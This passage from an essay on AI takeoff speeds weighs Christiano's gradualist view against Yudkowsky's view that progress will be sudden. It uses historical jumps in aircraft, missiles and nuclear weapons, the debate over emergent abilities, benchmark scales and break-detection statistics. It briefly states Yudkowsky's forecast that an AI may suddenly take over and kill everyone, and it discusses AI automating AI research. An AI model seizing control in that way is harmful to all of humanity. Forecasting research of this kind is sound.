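The third step concerns financial incentives. Christiano reasoned that if a company could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have gained by raising half as much to train a weaker AI that could still transform the world. The owner would have earned enormous profits during those six months.

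Progress can be gradual in this sense and still be fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, expects the change to be sudden. He argued this against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In 2021 he went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then debated it with him. In that exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he mostly accepts the first step of Christiano's argument but denies that it implies gradual progress. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor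 went critical in Chicago, it was an almost critical pile. The Wright brothers had prototypes before the Flyer, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower.

He mainly disputes the second step. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He forecasts that the world economy will keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, with no period of very fast growth beforehand.

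Each of the four steps has failed at least once in the history of technology. How a step fails affects whether the trend jumps or bends, and how much of the change an observer could have predicted.

### Aircraft that could not cross the ocean

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest Atlantic liners didn't average until around 1909. Grace points out that if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean, it would have been just six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required flying about 1,600 miles. So designers made aircraft faster for sixteen years without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic.

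In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the record-holding liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts their speed at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of trend.

A record jumps when a new technology passes a threshold on a second measure, in this case range. The rate of improvement often changes too, because the record then follows the new technology's progress. On these figures, liners gained roughly 0.3 knots a year between 1884 and 1909, while aircraft raised the record by about 3.6 knots a year between 1919 and 1938.

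A plot of Atlantic crossing speeds would have shown some eighty years of liners getting slightly faster, but not that the range of aircraft was approaching 1,600 miles. The *Daily Mail* evidently thought a crossing by air was within reach, since it offered a large prize for the first one.

The case is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument than the 351-year figure makes it seem. People built aircraft that couldn't cross the Atlantic but were useful for other things, and the speed of those aircraft improved in stages. The jump appears only in a measure that excluded them. On a related page, AI Impacts notes that crossing speed seems to have attracted more attention in the age of liners, when progress was more incremental. It takes this as weak evidence that jumps are more common in measures that get less attention.

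### Rockets overtake aircraft

The first intercontinental missile made a larger jump in the same record, and anyone with school physics could have worked out its approximate size beforehand. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees to land a distance *R* away crosses the ground at a speed of

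$$v=\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 km, this comes to roughly 7,000 knots, which is also Grace's figure. The Lockheed Constellation, an airliner that set the record in 1945, managed 288. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean at all therefore had to be about 24 times faster.

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in August 1957. These missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

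Grace argues that someone tracking the speeds of both rockets and aircraft could have forecast this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster, and rockets would break the Atlantic speed record once they had the range to cross it. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 320 km, for which the formula gives 2,400 knots, more than eight times the Constellation's speed. The jump's date would have been harder to forecast than its size, because it depended on secret military programmes.

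The rate of progress did not change comparably after this jump. A projectile much faster than about 15,000 knots goes into orbit instead of coming down, so there was little room for further improvement.

When one technology overtakes another, whether the performance record jumps depends on when people switch. If they switch as soon as the new technology matches the old one, the record starts improving faster from that point but doesn't jump. If something delays the switch until the new technology is far ahead, as limited range did for both aircraft and rockets, the record jumps. Christiano accepts that a faster-improving competitor can produce a very large gain, but he expects people to start using it while it is still slightly worse than its predecessor.

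### A physical threshold that people understood late

In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, so one fission leads to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> fissions after *n* generations. Yudkowsky uses this as his model of how a small change in design can have an enormous effect. If *k* is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size over 10,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

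As *k* crosses 1, the reaction goes from slow decay to slow growth per generation. This is technically a bend rather than a jump, but the generations in a bomb last a tiny fraction of a second, so people experience it as a jump. A bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion at all, rather than a slightly weaker one.

The people building the Chicago reactor did have a warning, though. A pile below the threshold multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1−*k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as the pile grew and used the counts to predict when it would go critical, so an almost-critical pile was very useful for forecasting, even though Yudkowsky is right that it was useless as a power source.

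The critical mass alone doesn't explain a jump in explosive power equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace also cites the new source of energy and how late people understood that nuclear weapons were possible. Engineers usually start on a technology when it is barely worth having, and its early versions perform poorly. Nuclear weapons skipped that stage because they were already well worth trying to develop on a huge scale by the time anyone understood that they were possible.

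Physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and at first discussed it openly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on it, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

### Who pays, and for what

Christiano's third step assumes that people recognise a valuable technology and invest in it early. Yudkowsky responds with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are things that could be discovered but that hardly anyone knows yet. If the route to AGI contains a secret, one group might spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Yudkowsky grants that some industries have no such secrets, and gives chipmaking as an example of many small gains adding up. But he thinks major advances more often come from areas that had received little investment, even if the surrounding field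 was well funded.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is a case of concentrated investment. It cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Christiano sees it as close to the limit of what is plausible. In a second conversation that September, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he first said that the project took a large fraction of America's resources for weapons, then corrected himself to a couple of per cent of munitions spending. The correction weakens his case, because a government that can produce such a jump with a small part of its arms budget doesn't have to be desperate to try.

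Yudkowsky suggested that someone could surely draw a graph in which nuclear weapons look like a continuation of the existing trend, especially if it showed destruction per dollar. Christiano answered that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurd improvement on that measure.

The Paris Gun of 1918 was a much cheaper project, which Germany built to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous known record was about one mile. The altitude was a by-product of the range. By the simple physics used for missiles, a shell fired at 45 degrees has to rise about 19 miles to land 75 miles away, and one fired more steeply has to rise higher. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

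A burst of spending on one project tends to produce a jump, while spending that stays high is more likely to produce a bend. Observers can anticipate either from budgets, unless the budgets are secret. Unusual motives are much harder to anticipate, because engineers could build countless things that nobody has yet wanted. Sometimes one person's persistence affects when a jump happens but hardly changes its size. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Without him, the cable might have come years later, but it would still have replaced a voyage of more than a week.

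### When progress speeds up its own causes

Christiano's fourth step assumes that smooth causes have smooth effects. This is doubtful if a technology helps to improve itself, as AI would if it took over AI research.

Christiano expects AI's takeover of research to be visible. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, and AI systems produce one unit in the first year and double their output every year. The yearly totals are 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228. AI's share is hard to notice for the first few years and passes the human share in year 8. Growth in the total rises over several years rather than in one jump, from 1% in year 2 to 39% in year 8.

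Full feedback is faster, because better AI also shortens the time to the next improvement. In an extreme case that Christiano and colleagues discussed, AI output doubles once a year while humans do the research, then in six months, then in three, and so on. Because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would fit into a single year. The series would eventually stop, but if output were measured only once a year, the growth could look like an enormous jump.

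The researcher Tom Davidson makes a less extreme forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement has a threshold, as a chain reaction does, and that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, proposed clarifying his disagreement with Christiano by asking how long a given AI system would take to improve itself to a superhuman level without human help. For a weak system, the answer is "never". On her reading, Yudkowsky expects the answer to drop from "never" to a fairly short time, while Christiano expects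 it to drop to a long time and then shrink.

Christiano guessed that this time would halve each year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the two-year system would have finished long before the two-hour one existed. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system would come first, but he doesn't agree that it would come more than two years earlier.

If AI resembles a reactor, the closest thing to Fermi's neutron counter is a measure of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They suggest planners should revise any assumption of a long wait for AGI if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Their report, which language models largely drafted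 for the research organisation RAND, also says the leading AI companies are best placed to track this. Outsiders might therefore see much less of the warning than the companies do.

Christiano himself expects a sudden takeoff in one case. If people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and that barrier suddenly disappears, years of improvement would take effect at once. The barrier would hold back the effects of better AI much as limited range kept aircraft from crossing the Atlantic before 1919.

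### Crowded fields and many parts

The main gradualist reply to these cases is that large gains come easily only where few people have looked for them. Christiano's example is Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength, with little funding. Then the AI company DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano estimated that its program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of trend. He lowered this to about 10 years after allowing for extra computing power and a rating method that overrates strong programs.

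He argues that this can't easily happen again in AI as a whole, because big companies already work in the field and have made the easy improvements. A new technique can still transform a single project, but probably not the best system in the field. He said in 2021 that new ideas in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, increasingly helped only as much as a modest increase in the size of the model. Yudkowsky answered that a crowded field can still contain problems that few people are working on. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was working on Go.

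The intercontinental missile is difficult to reconcile with the view that progress is gradual. Two superpowers spent heavily on delivering weapons across oceans, yet the record still jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Heavy investment makes people less likely to overlook an easy gain, but it can't remove a physical threshold.

Gradualists also point out that most important quantities depend on many parts, which improve at different times. If 100 equally important parts each have independent random yearly shocks of 30%, their average has shocks of only about 3%, because the typical shock to the average shrinks with the square root of the number of parts. Grace finds the idea intuitive, but notes that her eight trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, although one might have expected them to be, since such measures have few parts.

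Yudkowsky accepts that averaging applies to world output, so he expects output to stay on trend until AI bypasses the economy entirely. But averaging smooths progress only if the parts improve independently. He thinks general intelligence doesn't meet that condition, because a fairly small change between the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans improved performance at almost everything, from chipping handaxes to building reactors.

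Christiano answers that AI developers select for usefulness, which evolution didn't do with animals, so useful abilities should arrive earlier and in weaker forms in AI. He also thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, and that primate brains had already been growing for a long time. Yudkowsky asks why elephants aren't then as intelligent as people, since their brains are three or four times heavier. Christiano replies that elephants use their brains mostly to run large bodies.

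### What would count against each side

Yudkowsky concedes that if human intelligence came from steadily adding more of the same as brains evolved, intelligence would be less frightening than he thinks. He also said that if AI clearly caused world output to grow 10% in one year, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own.

Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. A product worth $100 billion a year that came out of nowhere would also count against his own view. When the two talked again later in 2021, Yudkowsky proposed a case that he thought would, if true, refute Christiano's view of modern AI. A program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. But Yudkowsky was having trouble finding out how many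 frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number nobody could say how far ahead of trend EfficientZero was.

Both positions can accommodate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. A gradualist can point to the inputs, since Sarma and colleagues find that trends in computing power and in scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have real predictive value. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can point to results in the same report: leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and expert forecasts of AGI have moved from mid-century towards the near term in only five years. The experts evidently didn't learn from the regular inputs when particular abilities would arrive.

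Coding assistants allow a sharper comparison because Christiano made a rough forecast about them in 2021. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach some annual revenue below $10 million and then double it every year. Even from $10 million in 2021, that would give only $160 million in 2025. The company behind Cursor, a single coding assistant, said in November 2025 that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year. Christiano's growth rate was much too low, but underestimating a growth rate is different from missing a jump, because fast exponential growth is still a steady trend. The outcome is even weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's view, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

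World output doesn't yet favor Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's either. It has not come close to growing by 19% a year, but Christiano expected that only shortly before the most powerful AI, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect it at all. The speed of AI research is a more direct test. Christiano expects a time when AI makes the whole field twice as fast, perhaps followed six months later by another doubling, and METR's evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is relevant to whether this has begun. But Yudkowsky doubts that the speed of the field is a meaningful quantity. When Christiano asked whether they could at least measure how fast AI was improving, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis.

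## How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis has no obvious answer, and the choice of axis can make the same history look smooth or sudden. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase is larger on a linear axis than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic axis it is about 1.3 doublings in a series that had already doubled many times.

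On a linear axis, any fast exponential seems to be taking off just now. A logarithmic axis removes that illusion but can make a real jump hard to see. On a logarithmic axis that runs from one to a million, a sudden 50% rise takes up about 3% of the height.

### Floors and ceilings

Test scores have a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that really bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while really good and extremely good models both score 100%. (Guessing raises the floor to 25% on four-option questions.) Scores can only differ between those limits, and AI models usually pass through that range quickly.

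Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its score on each of two tests, equally difficult overall, follows a logistic S-curve as ability rises. The broad test has questions ranging from easy to hard, while the questions on the narrow test are all about equally hard, which makes its curve four times as steep.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
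| Broad test | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Narrow test | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the narrow test would report almost no progress for three years, a huge leap in the next two, and then a standstill.

### Ten correct steps

All-or-nothing marking has a similar effect. If a task needs ten correct steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

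| Accuracy per step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the whole task | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the success rate, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80.

Both rows are valid. If the ten steps are the digits of a bank account number, the customer cares about the second row, because nine correct digits won't get the money to the right person. A forecaster should watch the first row, because it changes long before the success rate does.

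### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that large language models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and then did much better.

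Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had proposed, so GPT-3's chance-level scores did not show that the design was incapable of the task.

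Wei and colleagues themselves raised the problem of all-or-nothing scores. On six of the tasks, they found that larger models assigned a higher probability to the right answer even at sizes where scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because the jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explained most of it. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. A model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct token. If loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly

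$$\text{accuracy}\approx e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup> is the loss per token, *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. Suppose the loss starts at 0.8 and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. On ten-token answers, accuracy over five sizes is 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%, which looks like an ability appearing from nowhere. The average number of wrong tokens is 5.5, 3.3, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.5, which falls from the start.

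Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. For LaMDA, another Google model, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers scored the probability the model gave to each option. This directly answers the point about classification tasks, at least for LaMDA.

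The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench results used those two rules anyway. The arithmetic tests also covered only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they give little evidence of the curve's shape in that gap.

A smooth score can also be hard to predict. Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which starts from the observation that researchers can predict a model's overall loss well but its specific abilities much less well.

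### Jumps that survive a better score

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that some jumps persist as two-peaked results. If researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs acquire the ability and others don't, with few in between. The average over the runs can then rise gradually even though no single run does.

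*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment. A pass mark could not have produced these changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites other sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside the models.

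Much of this newer evidence comes from following one model through its training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so both findings can be true. A model may learn to carry digits quite suddenly during training, while accuracy across finished models still rises smoothly with size.

A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. In grokking, a small model memorises its training examples, makes no progress on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to solve them. Researchers studied this in models learning a type of arithmetic and found that the general method had developed gradually throughout the plateau. Berti and colleagues therefore argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, by which they mean a new internal mechanism rather than a higher score.

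*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a jump still appears with a different score, a different prompt and a different selection of questions. The last check matters because mixing easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows on its own.

### Many jumps that add up to a smooth curve

A measure can also hide jumps. In the quantisation model, which Michaud and others proposed in 2023, a language model learns many separate skills and may learn each one all at once. Barez and colleagues explain that the total loss can still fall smoothly because some skills are needed far more often than others.

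Suppose a model learns skills in order of importance, each in a sudden jump, and the *k*th skill removes an amount of error proportional to 1/*k*². After ten skills about 6% of the original error is left, and after 100 about 0.6%. The eleventh skill removes nearly 9% of the remaining error, which might be visible on a graph. The 101st removes 1%, which probably wouldn't be. The total error still follows an almost perfectly regular curve, with ten times as many skills leaving about a tenth of the error.

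In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps in a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. One digit of the answer can depend on several skills, learned at different times, whose effects blur together in that digit's loss. To separate these effects, they tracked the loss on each digit and split every change in it by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved. Then they grouped digits that had improved at the same times in the same direction.

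In one group, 97% of the digits required carrying a one. Grouping digits by ordinary loss curves instead produced no group above 51%. More than a third of the groups found by the new method improved suddenly after the overall curve had levelled off, while none of those found from ordinary curves did. A second model, trained on Wikipedia, showed similar breakthroughs in grammar.

These models had 9 million and 40 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The researchers also looked in the directions where the loss curved most sharply, so their results show that hidden jumps exist but not what share of learning happens in jumps.

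### How the ECI and the time horizon are built

Epoch AI deals with floors and ceilings by combining about 40 benchmarks, covering about 200 models, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that every model has a single capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α, linked by

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

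With α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores. This lets it compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided other models and benchmarks connect them. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI could put GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150.

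METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula, but METR measures difficulty directly by timing skilled people on each task:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If α is 1 and the logarithm counts doublings, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 23 minutes.

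Lewis estimates that each six-point gain in a model's total score on METR's tasks doubles its time horizon. If successive models gained six points a year, their scores would therefore rise linearly and their time horizons exponentially. Lewis argues that the nearly straight graph of the ECI and the steep curve of time horizons show essentially the same trend on different axes.

### Units of unequal size

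Lewis's main argument is that neither measure has equal units, so a one-unit gain can represent more improvement at one point on the scale than at another. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. If the units are unequal, a line can bend even when progress is steady.

Under the ECI's logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% is as large an improvement as going from 73% to 88%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well, but would size these gains differently. Lewis thinks this affects only the details. He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Both the ECI and the time-horizon series steepened around 2024. At about that time, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and researchers released many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step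 reasoning. The newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those from before 2024. If they measure mostly what the new models do best, some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests.

METR's set of tasks also combines two kinds of task. Very short software actions make up roughly the easiest quarter, and most of the rest are longer tasks. The models' scores began rising faster around the point where they moved from the short actions to the longer tasks. A long task is roughly a series of short actions that must all succeed, so, as with the ten-step task, a steady gain in reliability would make the score rise faster. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore share a flaw rather than confirm each other.

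Lewis calls his evidence on the ECI far from conclusive, because it would look the same if Epoch AI's model had correctly allowed for steeper tests. He gives a clearer example of a problem with the formula. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated time horizon *falls* by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task.

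A task's length also depends on whom METR times. METR's engineers completed tasks taken from its own code about ten times faster than the people it had hired to set the times. Using faster people would divide every time horizon by roughly the same number, which wouldn't change the shape of the trend on a logarithmic axis. But Lewis also suggests that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty. If so, doublings of task length would be closer to equal steps in difficulty than added minutes are, and exponential growth in the time horizon would mean steady growth in ability. He considers the objection that employers pay by the hour, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. Minutes could then be the better unit for measuring usefulness, even if doublings are better for measuring ability, though he doubts that usefulness follows the time horizon closely.

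Epoch AI reports that in simulations it could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But simulations can't show whether real tests changed in character at the same time as the models did.

### What survives a change of scale

Stretching or squeezing an axis never changes which of two models is higher, but it often changes whether a trend appears to bend. Taking logarithms, for example, turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

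A large enough jump shows up on any reasonable scale. On a linear axis, the first atomic bombs raised explosive power per unit of weight by about 3,000 times as much as the previous thousand years had in total. On a logarithmic axis, they still raised it by more than five times as much. A simple ranking of explosives is not a reasonable scale here, because it would show the bomb moving up only one place. Lewis accepts that people can rule out absurd scales and can compare some very unequal gaps. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than that between Iceland and the United States, even though democracy has no natural unit.

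The time that rivals take to catch up is also unaffected by the choice of scale, because it depends only on who was ahead and when. Sempere's figure of 41 years for rivals to catch up with the *Great Eastern* would be the same if he had squared every length. But nobody can know this time until the rivals catch up, and it will be long if they don't try.

Lewis recommends measuring specific outcomes instead of general ability, such as cyberattacks, insurance premiums or unemployment, which have their own units. But these outcomes can follow a different pattern from ability. In his view, coding agents have transformed software engineering, while the time horizon stayed on trend. A steady improvement may change little until it passes the point where people can use it, as with aircraft before they could cross the Atlantic.

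### One release or a hundred

Graphs of AI progress usually date a model by its release date, which the company chooses. Suppose the leading company's best internal model improves by one point every month. If the company releases each version, the public graph shows twelve small steps a year. If it releases only the December version and no rival fills the gap, the graph shows eleven flat months and a jump of twelve points. The research is identical, but the largest step is a twelfth of the year's total in the first case and all of it in the second. AI Impacts' method finds no jump in a regular staircase, so it would find none in either case.

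The effect reverses on a scale of ranks. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a far better model ready for 1 January 2027. If it releases only that model, the top rank rises by one place in about six months, which looks like a slowdown. If it first releases 100 small upgrades, the same progress looks like an unprecedented burst. Plotting each model by the date it finished training would remove much of the distortion, but companies don't always publish those dates.

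## Statistical tests for a jump, a bend or neither

Once an analyst has settled on a measure and a scale, a single equation covers a steady trend, a jump and a bend:

$$y=a+bt+c\,S+d\,(t-t_0)\,S$$

This is the hospital researchers' equation with simpler letters. The term *c* is the jump, *d* is the change in rate, and both are zero on a steady trend. The date of the last reading before the break is *t*₀, and *S* is 0 up to that reading and 1 afterwards.

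The equation shows why the series 10, 11, 12, 13, followed by either 15, 16, 17 or 15, 17, 19, is ambiguous in year 5. If the break comes just after year 4, the reading of 15 gives only one equation, *c* + *d* = 1, for two unknowns. Year 6 gives a second, because the excess over the old trend is then *c* + 2*d*, which is 1 for the jump and 2 for the bend.

Two readings are enough only if they contain no noise. If each reading has a random error of typical size σ, and the old trend is known exactly, the standard error of *d* after *m* new readings is

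$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}}$$

An analyst who wants *d* = 1 to stand at least two standard errors from zero has to wait longer as the noise grows:

| Typical error (σ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New readings needed | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Once the wait is more than a few readings, multiplying the noise by eight makes the wait about four times as long. In practice it is even longer, because four old readings don't determine the old trend exactly.

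### A known date: the Chow test

Suppose a law took effect on a known day and somebody wants to know whether a trend changed then. The Chow test compares one straight line through all *n* readings with two separate lines, one for each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

$$F=\frac{(E_1-E_2)/2}{E_2/(n-4)}$$

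*E*₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and *E*₂ is the sum around the two lines. The 2 is the number of coefficients the second line adds, and the 4 is the total for both lines.

Extending the bend to year 8 and moving each reading up or down by a quarter of a unit gives, for example, 10.25, 10.75, 11.75, 13.25, 15.25, 16.75, 18.75 and 21.25. For a break after year 4, *E*₁ is 3.12, *E*₂ is 0.5 and *F* is 10.5. If there were no break, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, an *F* at least that large would occur about 2.6% of the time. If the errors keep the same pattern but double in size, *F* falls to 2.6, and a larger *F* would occur by chance 19% of the time. Eight readings are then too few to detect the bend, even though the bend itself hasn't changed.

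A large *F* means that something about the line changed, and the separate estimates of *c* and *d* show what. In the quieter series, *d* is 1 with a standard error of 0.22, so the bend is clear. The estimate of *c* is 0, but its standard error is 0.52. With so few readings, a jump of up to about 1.5 units in either direction is also compatible with the data.

### An unknown date: scanning every possible break

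The date of a break is usually unknown. Running the Chow test at every possible date and choosing the one with the largest *F* can pick the wrong date. In the eight readings above, keeping at least three on each side leaves three possible dates. *F* is 17.7 for a break after year 3, 10.5 after year 4 and 4.8 after year 5, so this method puts the break a year too early.

The largest *F* also needs its own critical value, because it is picked from many tests. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure for a scan is lower, but still well above 5%. According to MIT lecture notes by Anna Mikusheva, statisticians knew of the scan long before Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how its largest *F* is distributed when there is no break. According to the Stata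 manual page for *estat sbsingle*, Andrews also recommended excluding the first and last 15% of the readings as possible break dates if the researcher has no better information. A line fitted to only two or three readings at one end can have almost any slope.

Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) show how much the choice of critical value can matter. He scanned a forecasting equation for American GDP from 1960 to 2011 for a break, and the largest Wald statistic (a relative of *F*) was 27. If he had chosen that date in advance, the usual tables would have given a p-value of about 0.0003. Andrews's tables, which allow for the scan, give 0.008. Hansen then ran a bootstrap, simulating many series with no break and scanning each one. The largest statistic reached 27 in 10.6% of them, so the evidence for a break was no longer statistically significant. He concludes that in small samples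 the scan finds far too many breaks unless a bootstrap corrects it.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran the same kind of scan on two measures of how well AI models design experiments. On one measure, the largest *F* was 7.2. With 17 models, that would give a p-value of roughly 0.008 if the break date had been named in advance. Compared with 3,000 resampled series with no break, the p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single trend. On the other measure, the largest *F* was 26.5, a value the resampled series hardly ever reached. But when they redrew the data 1,000 times and repeated the scan, it chose the same date in only 48% of the draws. Treating the date as known would have narrowed their interval for the doubling time after the break by about a quarter.

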